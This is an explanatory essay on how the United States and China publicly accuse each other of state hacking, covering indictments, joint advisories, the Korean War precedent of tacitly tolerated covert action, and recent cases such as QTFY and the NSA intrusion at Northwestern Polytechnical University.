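# Public cyber accusations and denials between the United States and China, and the room they leave for tolerated sabotage

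## Who accuses whom, and what an open secret between rivals is

For more than a decade, the United States and China have accused each other of hacking, in public and often by name. American prosecutors have charged Chinese soldiers and intelligence officers with breaking into companies and government offices. Chinese agencies have published reports on break-ins that they blame on the US National Security Agency, and have named some of its officers. China rejects nearly every accusation in general terms, while American officials mostly don't respond to China's. The usual term for such an accusation is public attribution, which means a government openly states that a named state, agency or person carried out a cyber operation.

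A government that finds out who attacked it can also keep quiet, and so can the attacker. American and Soviet pilots shot each other down over Korea for more than two years while both governments kept quiet about it. An open secret is an act whose author is widely known but which the governments concerned do not officially acknowledge.

### The agencies on each side

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, and its signals-intelligence units did much of the hacking that American investigators traced in the early 2010s. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, spies abroad, hunts spies at home, and relies heavily on private contractors. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who investigate intrusions into Chinese networks. Many of the reports accusing the NSA come from the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC)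 in Tianjin, which collects malicious software and warns the public about it. CVERC often works with Qihoo 360, a Beijing company whose antivirus software lets it observe infections on a great many Chinese computers.

On the American side, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks. Chinese reports usually call its hacking unit by an old name, Tailored Access Operations (TAO). The FBI investigates intrusions inside the United States. It belongs to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors can turn its findings into an indictment, a formal criminal charge. In *Attribution by Indictment*, Keitner counts more than a dozen such charges from 2014 onwards, ten of them in 2018, implicating China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. Congress added the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018. Clark and Oleson (2018)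 describe this as a response to continuing attacks by foreign states. CISA, which has no spies or prosecutors, helps the operators of power grids, pipelines and similar systems defend themselves, often through joint advisories, which are technical warnings that several agencies publish together.

In both countries, some agencies that spy also make public accusations. The NSA co-signs joint advisories, and the MSS publishes its own accusations.

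### How investigators trace an intrusion

Most attribution starts with what intruders leave behind. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes the usual clues. Hacking groups reuse software to save effort. Some tools are too common to identify anyone, but others are rare enough to work almost as a signature. Researchers concluded that the same people wrote Stuxnet and Duqu, two pieces of malicious code, because they shared key modules that nobody else had. Groups also reuse servers and domain names, and whoever rents a server leaves registration records with the company that owns it.

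When the Justice Department charged five PLA officers in 2014, it noted that their servers checked for instructions only during the Shanghai business day. The operators switched them off for lunch, overnight and at weekends.

A careful intruder can fake much of this evidence. Rid and Buchanan consider timing and language settings easy to forge, which is one reason investigators try to identify the person behind the machines. In June 2014 the American security firm CrowdStrike published an example. Its researcher Nathaniel Hartley began with a nickname, "cpyy", that turned up in several linked break-ins. Registration data tied the nickname to a man named Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder labelled "office" with pictures of military hats, equipment and a building. Hartley matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of PLA Unit 61486. Other security firms doubt the value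 of this kind of research into individuals, but Rid and Buchanan find the evidence convincing here.

States can trace an intrusion further than companies can, because they have spies. In 1998 American officials discovered that someone was copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The volume of forensic data at first overwhelmed the FBI. From early 1999 a military team added intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead photographs of particular buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Together, this evidence pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

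Evidence of that sort is the strongest and the hardest to publish. An intercepted phone call in which an officer orders a break-in is nearly conclusive, but releasing it would alert the officer, who could then change phones. Releasing a human source's report may get the source killed. So officials tend to publish the weaker, technical part of a case and ask the public to trust them on the rest. Rid and Buchanan think officials are too cautious, because publishing details makes an accusation more credible and helps other victims defend themselves.

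Tolerated attacks are hard to identify because a government that says nothing about an intrusion may not know who did it, or may know and stay silent because it wants to protect a source or has decided to let the matter pass. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a victim is ignorant or only pretending to be. A lack of known cases is therefore poor evidence either way about whether tolerated attacks exist.

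### Espionage, pre-positioning and sabotage

Intruders break into systems for different purposes, and a victim may forgive some but not others. A framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2017), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, lists extracting data, establishing persistence, and destroying hardware, software or data as separate actions. These actions correspond fairly closely to three terms that are important throughout this subject.

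Cyber espionage is breaking into a system to copy information from it. Between 2014 and 2015, hackers repeatedly broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department, and copied personal and biometric data on millions of federal employees. The original files stayed in place and the office kept working. China denied involvement.

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in order to be able to disrupt it later. For example, an intruder might steal an engineer's password at a water company and log in every few months to check that it still works, but otherwise touch nothing. The water keeps running, though the intruder could some day use that access to cut it off.

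Sabotage is deliberately damaging, disrupting or degrading a system, by physical means such as arson or by digital means. The standard digital example is Stuxnet, code that manipulated the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and Stuxnet made their components wear out and break over months or years.

Sabotage and spying are easier to define than to tell apart in practice. As a rule of thumb, Rid and Buchanan say, a saboteur tries to maximise the direct harm to the victim, while a spy tries to avoid any, to stay hidden and collect more. But an attack's result may not match its intention. An attack in 2012 disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and executives there suspected that the attackers had also tried and failed to hit the controls of oil production. A small power cut might be a warning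 shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident by a spy who was only looking around. Pre-positioning is even harder to classify, because the access needed to read a system is often enough to break it. The victim has to guess at the purpose, and two rivals who would both tolerate spying might guess differently.

### Knowing, telling and admitting

A rival can know who carried out an attack while the public has no idea. Even when the public knows too, no government has to admit anything. Identifying the culprit therefore doesn't settle whether the public knows or whether any government has admitted it.

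Poznansky and Perkoski distinguish two kinds of secrecy. A clandestine operation hides the act while it is under way. Nearly all hacking has to be clandestine, because a victim warned in advance would fix the vulnerability. A covert operation hides the sponsor, and whether to keep hiding the sponsor afterwards is a political decision. The attacker can deny everything, claim the attack in public, or tell the victim privately. They expect attackers to claim credit mainly when they want to frighten someone into doing something. A spy gains nothing by claiming credit, and neither does a saboteur who only wants the machine to stop working.

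The world learned roughly what had happened with Stuxnet. Current and former American officials even accepted responsibility, but only anonymously, so the admission was unofficial.

An official admission matters for legal and political reasons, even when everyone already knows what the state did. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that acts a state refuses to admit cannot serve as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law develops. Politically, other governments have to respond to an official admission, whereas they can decline to comment on a newspaper story.

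Official acknowledgement can also come from either side. The attacker can admit responsibility or the victim can make a formal accusation, and an open secret requires both to refrain. In disputes between Washington and Beijing, the accused government generally does not admit responsibility, but the victim makes public accusations. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021) explains such accusations partly by governments' wish to shape the political and normative environment of cyber operations, and partly by their sense that few other measures had worked.

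### Soviet pilots over Korea

Both sides kept quiet about Soviet pilots in the Korean War, the case that scholars of such arrangements keep returning to. China entered the war in late 1950 without a trained fighter force, and its troops and supplies had to cross bridges that American bombers could reach. Stalin was reluctant to help because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, he feared American strategic air power and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. He sent pilots anyway, in disguise. In American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby says they wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and were told to speak Korean over the radio. They were to keep away from territory held by United Nations forces so that the Americans would not capture any who came down.

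The disguise did not last, because the pilots slipped into Russian during dogfights and American listeners heard them. By the end of March 1951, the US Air Force's eavesdropping service was reporting firm signs of Soviet fighter pilots in combat. In July 1952, the secret American intelligence estimate *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist John Schuessler puts the Soviet deployment at between 40,000 and 70,000 people over the course of the war, including anti-aircraft crews. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft, though that number may well be too high.

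Washington kept this to itself. Paul Nitze, who then ran the State Department's policy planning, later explained that the American public would have demanded retaliation, and "we did not want war with the Soviets". Korean War Educator, a history website that carries the remark, adds that an American reporter had confirmed the Soviet presence in 1951 and that a general had admitted it. Both governments kept denying it even though the secret had leaked during the war. This matters today because people often assume that such an arrangement collapses at the first news story.

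Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, developed a theory of such episodes in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and then at book length in *Secret Wars* (2018). He calls what Washington did tacit collusion, meaning unspoken cooperation between rivals in which the victim keeps quiet about a covert act to avoid escalation. Carson borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. The rival governments share a backstage, where each can see what the other is doing, while the public is the audience and sees a limited war.

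Two mechanisms keep the arrangement going, one domestic and one between the adversaries. Once a leader announces that Soviet pilots are killing Americans, hawks at home will demand a response, and the leader may no longer be able to choose a small one. For the second mechanism, Austin Carson argues in an interview with E-International Relations (2019) that exposing a rival who has crossed a well-known limit suggests that the exposer doesn't care much for the limit either, while staying quiet suggests a wish to preserve it.

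American silence also depended on Soviet restraint. The July 1952 estimate judged that Moscow felt free to send more aircraft over North Korea, but was unlikely to believe it could send them over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. Carson said on a University of Chicago podcast (2020) that if Soviet pilots had started attacking American troops behind American lines, Washington might well have gone public to stop them and rally support. Nobody can check this counterfactual, but if he is right, the threat of exposure helped keep Soviet flights within bounds, and it could do so only because Washington had not yet carried it out.

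It is less clear how far Moscow was colluding. Winter-Levy writes that the Soviet Union had good reason to expect detection, which would make the disguise partly a message to Washington. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Stalin probably believed the secret would hold. In that case the disguise was meant only to conceal, and the cooperation began with the Americans. The victim's silence needs the same explanation on either reading.

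Four conditions seem to have made the open secret in Korea possible. Washington detected the Soviet pilots, which it had to do before it could choose to tolerate them. Washington and Moscow both feared a wider war, and each had reason to think the other did. They also had considerable control over disclosure, because the proof was in classified intercepts, the witnesses were mostly servicemen under orders, and no private company could listen to the radio traffic and publish a report with photographs. CrowdStrike later did something close to that with Unit 61486.

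Truman could also stay silent without looking weak, because he was openly fighting a war. Jessica Weeks, another contributor to the H-Diplo roundtable, observes that a leader who conceals a fight risks looking weak, and that democracies in Carson's cases mostly combined covert action with some open intervention that let the leader look tough. Carson concedes the risk but suggests that a president can reduce it by privately briefing hawkish members of Congress, for instance about a covert cyber retaliation.

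How widely the theory applies is open to dispute. By Schuessler's account, it gets both the outcome and the process right in 12 of the book's 16 interventions, which is a good result, though one scholar chose and coded the cases. Schuessler objects that these were wars the great powers could tolerate losing. When the stakes are high enough, defeat may look worse than escalation, and he says the logic would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson told E-International Relations that the theory covers sustained covert campaigns inside limited wars, and that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has other causes. He also warned that an attacker who trusts the victim to keep quiet has less reason to hold back.

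Spies, at least, do something similar in peacetime. Carson said on the University of Chicago podcast that counter-intelligence services track foreign agents closely but often leave them alone, because a government that exposes or expels them can expect the same treatment for its own. He said covert statecraft is now developing mainly in cyberspace. But he also thought that commercial satellites and amateur investigators have made it harder for governments to keep anything secret, and Winter-Levy complains that the book contains little on either point.

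The United States and China are not at war, but they are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence. Each has reasons to want the other's projects to go slowly, and agencies that could try to slow them. They also denounce each other's hacking so regularly that a new accusation is hardly news. Can two governments that routinely accuse each other in public still share a secret like the one in Korea, and could that secret be an act of sabotage?

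## How the United States publicly names Chinese hackers

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of PLA Unit 61398 in Shanghai with breaking into the networks of five companies and a trade union. It was the first time the United States had charged members of a foreign military with hacking. The officers allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse, which makes nuclear reactors, while it was building power stations in China. The FBI printed wanted posters with the officers' photographs.

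Prosecutors presented this as theft for the benefit of Chinese companies, which American officials have long distinguished from spying on governments. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment gives an example of this distinction in Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (2022), a joint volume by American and Chinese researchers. In 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the theft of files from the Office of Personnel Management. He added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and doubted that Americans would have passed up the same chance.

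### From soldiers to contractors

The next well-known case concerned the MSS. In December 2018 prosecutors in New York charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom they described as members of APT10. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", and security companies number the groups they follow.) The two men worked for a company in Tianjin and had allegedly acted with the city's MSS bureau. According to the charges, APT10 broke into firms that run other companies' computer systems, used that access to reach the clients, and also copied personal data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. Britain and several other allies issued their own statements accusing China.

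In February 2020 prosecutors again charged Chinese soldiers, this time four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute. They were accused of stealing the names, birth dates and social security numbers of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit bureau. Such data is probably more useful to a spy service than to a company, so the case did not fit well into the old distinction between commercial theft and ordinary spying. William Barr, then attorney general, said the United States does not normally charge other countries' soldiers and intelligence officers for what they do abroad, but he made an exception for stealing civilians' data on this scale.

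In July 2021 prosecutors announced charges against three officers of the MSS's branch in Hainan province and Wu Shurong, a hacker at a front company the officers had allegedly set up. Between 2011 and 2018 their group, APT40, allegedly stole trade secrets and research from organisations in a dozen countries, on subjects from submersibles to Ebola. On the day the charges became public, the White House also blamed hackers linked to the MSS for a mass break-in through Microsoft's Exchange email software. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan and NATO also issued statements, of varying strength. The European Union said only that the hacking came from Chinese territory.

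In March 2024, prosecutors charged seven members of APT31, who had allegedly worked through a company in Wuhan for the MSS's branch in Hubei province. According to the indictment, they sent thousands of emails with hidden tracking links to politicians, officials and critics of China. The Justice Department described the case as espionage and "transnational repression", which means harassing a government's opponents abroad. The American and British governments sanctioned the company and two of the hackers on the same day.

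A year later the department charged twelve people. Eight worked for i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking company whose internal files had leaked in 2024, two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, and two belonged to a group called APT27. The Justice Department described the hackers as employees or freelancers acting for that ministry and the MSS. Its list of victims in the i-Soon indictment included a large American religious organisation, Chinese dissidents, a state legislature and US government agencies. Prosecutors said i-Soon charged its Chinese government customers between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

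Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for hackers who got into telephone companies in the United States and many other countries. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory about them. The agencies named three Chinese companies as suppliers to the PLA and the MSS: Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. They warned that call records and similar data could let Chinese intelligence follow people's communications and movements around the world.

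Over eleven years, the accused changed from uniformed officers to intelligence officers with front companies, and then increasingly to the staff of private firms. The alleged conduct changed less, since every case involved copying information and none included a charge of sabotage. The American accusations that come closest to sabotage concern Volt Typhoon, a group that officials accuse of pre-positioning itself in American infrastructure.

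### What each instrument commits the government to

An indictment starts with a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear prosecutors' evidence in secret and decide whether it gives probable cause for a charge. The charge can stay sealed while there is some hope of catching the accused by surprise. An indictment requires more of the government than the other instruments do, at least in principle, because if a defendant appears, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the defence can examine the evidence. If the case relied on an intercepted phone call, the government might have to disclose the call, find a substitute or drop the charge. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to rely on evidence they can show a jury, such as server logs and emails that agents obtained with a warrant. The charge also stands until a court or a prosecutor ends it, which makes it awkward to withdraw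 when relations improve.

The Treasury can impose sanctions with less evidence than a prosecution needs. Sanctions freeze whatever the target owns in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target, though they may have little effect on a hacker in Chengdu with no American bank account. No judge has to approve them first, much of the evidence can stay classified, and the Treasury can lift them later. But Bateman points out that American law requires the government to publish the names of those it sanctions or prosecutes, so the Treasury can't impose sanctions secretly.

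Reward offers cost the government least of all, because it pays only if somebody provides useful information. The State Department offers up to $10 million for information about people who attack critical infrastructure on a foreign government's orders, and it made such an offer for the i-Soon defendants. The people most likely to respond are the hackers' colleagues and competitors, so an offer may create some distrust even if nobody claims the reward.

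Governments can publish a joint advisory without going to court or charging anyone. Any company can then check its own records for the internet addresses, files and methods listed in the advisory, but the hackers can also read the list and learn what to replace. Each agency has to accept the wording before it signs, which takes time, but thirteen governments are less likely than one to stop pursuing the matter.

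To get a seizure warrant, an FBI agent swears an affidavit setting out the evidence, and a judge signs the warrant after finding probable cause. When the target is a domain name, the government takes control of it and points it at an FBI server. One such order from the Justice Department provides for replacing the old site with a notice that shows law-enforcement emblems and the name of the court. A seizure does not require a defendant. If the hackers stay in China, probably no one will dispute the affidavit in court, so the evidence will go untested.

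The FBI has also used warrants to remove a Chinese spying program called PlugX from American computers. It applied repeatedly to a court in Pennsylvania, and the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* supports the application for the ninth warrant. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized 13 domains in a case that involved no hacking. Suspected Chinese agents had used them to offer easy money to Americans with security clearances.

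### QTFY: eight years from the first scan to the announcement

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an FBI affidavit in San Diego and announced that it had seized three domains. The same day, the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit that operates against foreign hackers, published an advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The hackers call themselves QTFY. The agencies tied the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private company founded in 2018.

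The earliest target in the advisory is the Department of Energy, whose network the group scanned in May 2018 without getting in. The FBI's investigation began in August 2019, according to The Bureau, a Canadian news site that published a detailed account of the affidavit. Hackers had twice failed to get through a remote-access device at NASA because NASA had already patched it. Agents traced the attacking address to an account in the name of a man in Changsha, and from there to a pair of Gmail addresses. They served Google with search warrants in November 2020 and again two months later, and found five connected accounts, some of which shared a user.

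The accounts held years of complaints from organisations the group had attacked using rented servers. In August 2020, an Ohio medical centre wrote to the hosting company that "attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong".

QTFY had built two main tools. The first, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable equipment. One server gave out tasks to a pool of rented machines, mostly outside China, and another collected the results. QScan held more than 200 ready-made attacks, and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. The second tool, QTRouter, hid the attackers' location by passing their traffic through a chain of commercial proxies and hijacked devices such as home routers, so that a break-in run from China could appear to come from a house near the victim. The hijacked devices were in more than 130 countries, according to an FBI official cited in The Record's *US takes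 down alleged Chinese hacking tools*.

In May 2024, a few days after a flaw in a widely used security gateway became public, the group took data from more than 300 organisations. The Bureau places them all in the United States, but the FBI, NSA and CNMF include victims around the world in that figure. In September the group used flaws that the manufacturer didn't yet know about against three Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and others. Investigators traced this access to a single internet address. A month later, one of the domains the government has since seized pointed to the same address.

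News coverage may have given readers an exaggerated idea of some of this hacking. *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, opened by reporting break-ins at all four. The advisory says the attempt on the Senate in March 2026 failed. It says only that the group used an attack against the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA in August 2019, and that the attempts on NASA that month failed. The laboratories and the 300 organisations are better examples of what QTFY achieved.

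The department said that QTFY's clients included the MSS and the PLA. The published evidence is more specific about the MSS. According to The Bureau, the FBI cited payments from the ministry. The advisory lists two MSS units that did business with the company. One had also dealt with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, from the Salt Typhoon case, and the other had given i-Soon two contracts in 2019. For the PLA, the agencies mention former soldiers who used their old contacts to win work. The FBI told The Record that QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government but did not name them.

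The government seized the domains under American money laundering law, which lets it take property bought with money sent across the border to promote certain crimes, including hacking. In February 2022, a QTFY account used a Chinese debit card to pay $85.70 through PayPal to register qt-team.com with a company in Phoenix. The second domain cost $43.83. QTFY had written the domain names directly into both programs, which relied on them to communicate and to check who was logging in, so the seizure disabled both programs.

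The advisory has some minor errors. It lists one Chinese company name beside three different organisations, and it gives one server different addresses in the text and the table. The agencies tell readers to vet the addresses before blocking any, since some of the activity goes back to 2017. These errors don't undermine the case against the company, but an advisory doesn't go through the checks that evidence gets at a trial.

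More than five years passed between the Google warrants and the announcement. Investigators seem to have spent at least part of that time gathering evidence, and nothing suggests that Washington had agreed to tolerate QTFY. But to an outsider, or to QTFY, a long investigation would have looked much the same as a decision to tolerate the group. Such gaps are common. Tom Uren's *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026) compares three disruptions of Chinese botnets, which are sets of hijacked devices under one controller. The botnet that Volt Typhoon used had run for nearly two years when the government disrupted it, and another, Raptor Train, had run for more than four.

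The purpose of some of the access is also unclear. The advisory's timeline includes remote-control software on Taiwanese energy-sector systems in 2021 and an American water district as a target in 2026, but gives no purpose for either. One of QTFY's platforms could knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Most of the known activity looks like espionage, but a customer could have bought the same access for another purpose.

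### The October 2026 advisory

Six weeks later, on 8 October, the NSA joined the FBI and others in an advisory about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government links. Its staff had helped hackers steal data from government bodies, manufacturers, hospitals and technology companies in the United States and abroad. The hackers also targeted American police forces and religious organisations. Some of the hackers used methods that match those of a group known as Flax Typhoon.

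The advisory of October 2026 was the third public accusation against Integrity Technology Group in about two years. In September 2024 the FBI took apart Raptor Train, a botnet that the government attributed to the company. The Justice Department reported in *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* that the botnet had more than 200,000 devices and that the hackers had tried and failed to stop the operation. The Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025.

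The wording of the advisory titles has become a little looser. The 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon had "Chinese State-Sponsored Actors" in its title, while the two from 2026 have "China-Linked" and "Chinese Government-linked". This may only reflect how the hackers do business, since a contractor with several customers is harder to describe as an arm of the state. The newer wording also leaves open how much of the contractor's work Beijing ordered.

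### Why Washington does it

Bateman finds several purposes for publicly naming hackers, which overlap and vary from case to case. Officials cite deterrence most often, and it was the most common explanation in Sasha Romanosky and Benjamin Boudreaux's survey of fifteen senior American professionals.

Public accusations can be meant to deter a whole state, in the hope that embarrassment or criticism from other countries will persuade its government to give up some kinds of hacking altogether. Most American experts doubt that shame is enough, because the gains from hacking outweigh the damage to a government's reputation, so Washington tends to add sanctions or charges. Whether this combination works is disputed, and supporters and skeptics both mainly cite a 2015 agreement between China and the United States. A public accusation also shows third countries how well Americans can trace intruders,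 which a private complaint to Beijing would not.

Public naming can also target individuals. A hacker named in an indictment can't safely travel to many countries and may never get a job with a legitimate security company. The hacker's unit may have to replace its servers, investigate how it was caught, or drop the person. Bateman expects this to hinder hackers rather than stop them. Some hackers are proud of being indicted, and many American experts think the effect has weakened as the announcements have become routine.

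Informing defenders is a more modest purpose and easier to see. Much of the 36-page QTFY advisory lists addresses that companies can look for in their records. The government could publish these lists without naming China, but naming it gets more press coverage and helps potential victims guess what the intruders want.

Signalling means telling a rival which operations are unacceptable. A diplomat could do that in private, but Bateman thinks a public accusation may come across as more serious because it can expose the accuser's sources and methods. American statements tend to call an operation "irresponsible" or "destabilizing" without naming a rule it broke. Bateman suggests this is partly because Washington may want to do something similar itself. The vague wording makes it hard to tell what the United States would tolerate.

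Another purpose of naming Chinese hackers is to bring in allies. American officials stressed that NATO had never condemned Chinese hacking before July 2021, and they hoped that joining in would lead to more sharing of intelligence. This purpose is clear in the Salt Typhoon advisory, which 13 countries joined, but absent from the QTFY advisory, which only American agencies signed.

Bateman adds two more purposes, shaping international norms and satisfying the public at home. An administration that says nothing after a serious attack may look weak. It also can't always keep the matter quiet, because private companies may name the hackers first. The security company Mandiant published its report on Unit 61398 more than a year before the Justice Department unsealed its charges.

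Bateman also looked for American government accusations that later proved wrong, and found none. No one can confirm that record without access to classified files, but leaks and competing reports from private companies make it risky for the government to lie. The drawbacks Bateman lists include public pressure to retaliate, which Washington had feared over Korea, and the possibility that accusing China of some operations implies approval of the rest.

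### Who has reached an American court

Very few of the accused have been arrested. The six sets of charges from 2014 to March 2025 described above cover 34 people, and none of them is publicly known to have been arrested. China does not hand over its citizens, so an arrest depends on a defendant travelling to a country that will. After the QTFY seizure, Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that state-sponsored hackers "will be stopped and prosecuted", as MeriTalk reported, but prosecuting them has been harder than stopping them.

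The main exception is Xu Zewei. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in 2025 after a flight from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. Prosecutors say that China's Ministry of State Security directed Xu to steal American research on COVID-19. They also link Xu to the Microsoft Exchange hack that the White House blamed on China in July 2021. Italy extradited Xu on 25 April 2026, and the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* lists nine counts, covering February 2020 to June 2021. Zhang Yu is a co-defendant. Xu's lawyer, Dan Cogdell, told TechCrunch that Xu pleaded not guilty to all charges. At the end of April, Xu was in custody in Houston, and the Justice Department said a detention hearing was set for 30 April.

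Two earlier cases are borderline. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman arrested in Canada in 2014, admitted helping two hackers in China steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other companies, and was sentenced to nearly four years in prison. Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, was arrested in 2018 when he went to Belgium to meet a supposed source from an American aircraft-engine maker. His case was mostly about recruiting engineers. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, and Washington sent him home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

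## How Chinese agencies publicly name the NSA

Chinese officials complained about American hacking for years before they described much of it. In September 2022, an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press (2022) noted that China had rarely disclosed specific attacks. A newsletter issue from the same month, Pekingnology's *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university, INFRASTRUCTURE, & ~80 countries*, called this the "silent victim" approach.

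An early exception came in March 2020, when the private company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of having spied for eleven years on Chinese aviation companies, research institutes, oil companies and government offices. Its main evidence was that malicious files it had collected in China matched CIA tools that WikiLeaks had described in 2017. A later overview, 360 Digital Security Group's *APT organization analysis*, covers six tools that the company attributes to the CIA, including Grasshopper and AfterMidnight.

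Chinese government agencies began to make detailed accusations regularly in 2022. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the American security company SentinelOne, argues in *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024) that Beijing was reacting to July 2021, when the United States and its allies jointly condemned Chinese hacking. He infers this motive from the timing, and the 2020 report shows that the wish to accuse the Americans was somewhat older. From early 2022, state media published English articles alongside the technical reports. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, and in 2022 it mentioned the agency in connection with hacking 24 times.

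Cary also thinks the earlier silence was a matter of policy. Chinese companies had the skill to write such reports and had probably been doing so since at least 2016, but kept them private. Yuan Hong, a Global Times reporter, suggests otherwise in *证据确凿!网络攻击西北工业大学的是美国国家安全局*, an article of September 2022. Yuan credits one investigation with ending an American advantage of "one-way transparency", in which the Americans could see into Chinese networks without being seen. Cary's account implies that Beijing knew of American hacking and kept quiet, as Washington did about the Soviet pilots, while Yuan's implies that Beijing mostly did not know. Outsiders can't tell which is right, and Beijing may simply have wanted to avoid publicising its own weak defences.

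### The university in Xi'an

Yuan was writing about Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on aircraft, spacecraft and ships. The city's police received a report of a cyberattack in April 2022, according to 21ST's *西北工业大学遭网络攻击,源头是美国国家安全局* (2022). On 22 June the university announced that foreign hackers had sent staff and students emails containing malicious code to steal their correspondence and personal data. The next day, the police of Xi'an's Beilin district said they had opened a case. They blamed foreign hackers and criminals but named no country.

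On 5 September, a joint team from CVERC and 360 made the accusation much more specific by blaming TAO, the NSA's hacking unit. The team published its findings in CVERC's *西北工业大学遭美国NSA网络攻击事件调查报告(之一)*, the first of two reports that month. It had taken several malicious programs from the university's computers and used them to reconstruct a long intrusion.

In this account, the hackers first used two unpublished flaws in SunOS, an old operating system, to take over busy servers they could hide behind. The servers belonged to universities and companies, mainly in countries near China. The hackers sent the attack through 54 intermediate machines in 17 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. Two cover companies, Jackson Smith Consultants and Mueller Diversified Systems, allegedly bought internet addresses in Egypt, the Netherlands and Colombia from an American firm. A TAO employee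 using the name "Amanda Ramirez" allegedly bought domain names and a security certificate.

The hackers then broke into a server at the edge of the university's network and installed a program called Second Date on the devices that connected the network to the internet. Second Date could pick out one person's web traffic and redirect it to Foxacid, a system that attacks the visitor's browser. Someone trying to open an ordinary website could have their computer taken over.

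Once inside, the hackers controlled machines with a program called NOPEN and used another, Stoic Surgeon, to hide its files. A third program, Drinking Tea, recorded the passwords of the people who maintained the network, and a fourth, Toast Bread, edited the logs afterwards. CVERC says the hackers took equipment settings and other technical data about how the university ran its network. It also says TAO stole more than 140 gigabytes of data, but that figure covers targets across China, not just the university.

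The second report, of 27 September, extended the accusations to telephone networks. The hackers had allegedly used stolen firewall passwords to get into Chinese operators' systems, look up people in sensitive positions, and send the results to the NSA. American officials later accused the Salt Typhoon hackers of something very similar. CVERC added that TAO had the same kind of access in at least 80 countries. All of this would be espionage. CVERC did not accuse TAO of damaging anything at the university.

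### From the tools to TAO

CVERC's strongest argument is that most of the tools used against the university matched or closely resembled hacking programs stolen from the NSA, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in 2016 and 2017. Of the 41 tools CVERC counted, 16 were identical to programs in the leak and 23 were about 97 percent similar. The other two had no counterpart in the leak but needed TAO's other programs to work.

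The obvious objection is that anyone could have used the tools after the leak. *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' list of cyber operations, mentions researchers who doubted the accusation because one tool was more than ten years old and had been public for more than five. CVERC answered that some of the programs had reached Chinese computers before the leak. That would rule out most other suspects, but CVERC did not publish the dates or the files.

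The first report helps CVERC a little here because it names Robert Joyce as the head of TAO at the time of the attack and says he held that post from 2013 to 2017. So at least part of the intrusion seems to have happened in those years, when one would expect to find old NSA tools. But this leaves the April 2022 emails, which started the public case, without a clear connection to the NSA.

Like the American case against the PLA officers, the Chinese case uses the hackers' working hours as evidence. NOPEN needs a person at the keyboard, and CVERC found that 98 percent of the attacks took place between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in Beijing, or 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the American east coast. It found none on American weekends, on Memorial Day or Independence Day, or over Christmas. It also found that the hackers used American English and American keyboards. Rid and Buchanan's warning that timing and language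 settings are easy to forge applies to both governments' cases.

One hacker also mistakenly ran a script without changing its settings, and the error message revealed the name of a folder on their own computer, "autoutils", which CVERC says is TAO's name for a directory of tools. Pekingnology's translation dates this to 5:36 p.m. Beijing time on 16 May, in a year that CVERC left out. That was 5:36 a.m. in Washington, well outside the office hours in the same report, so it may be part of the 2 percent of activity that fell outside them.

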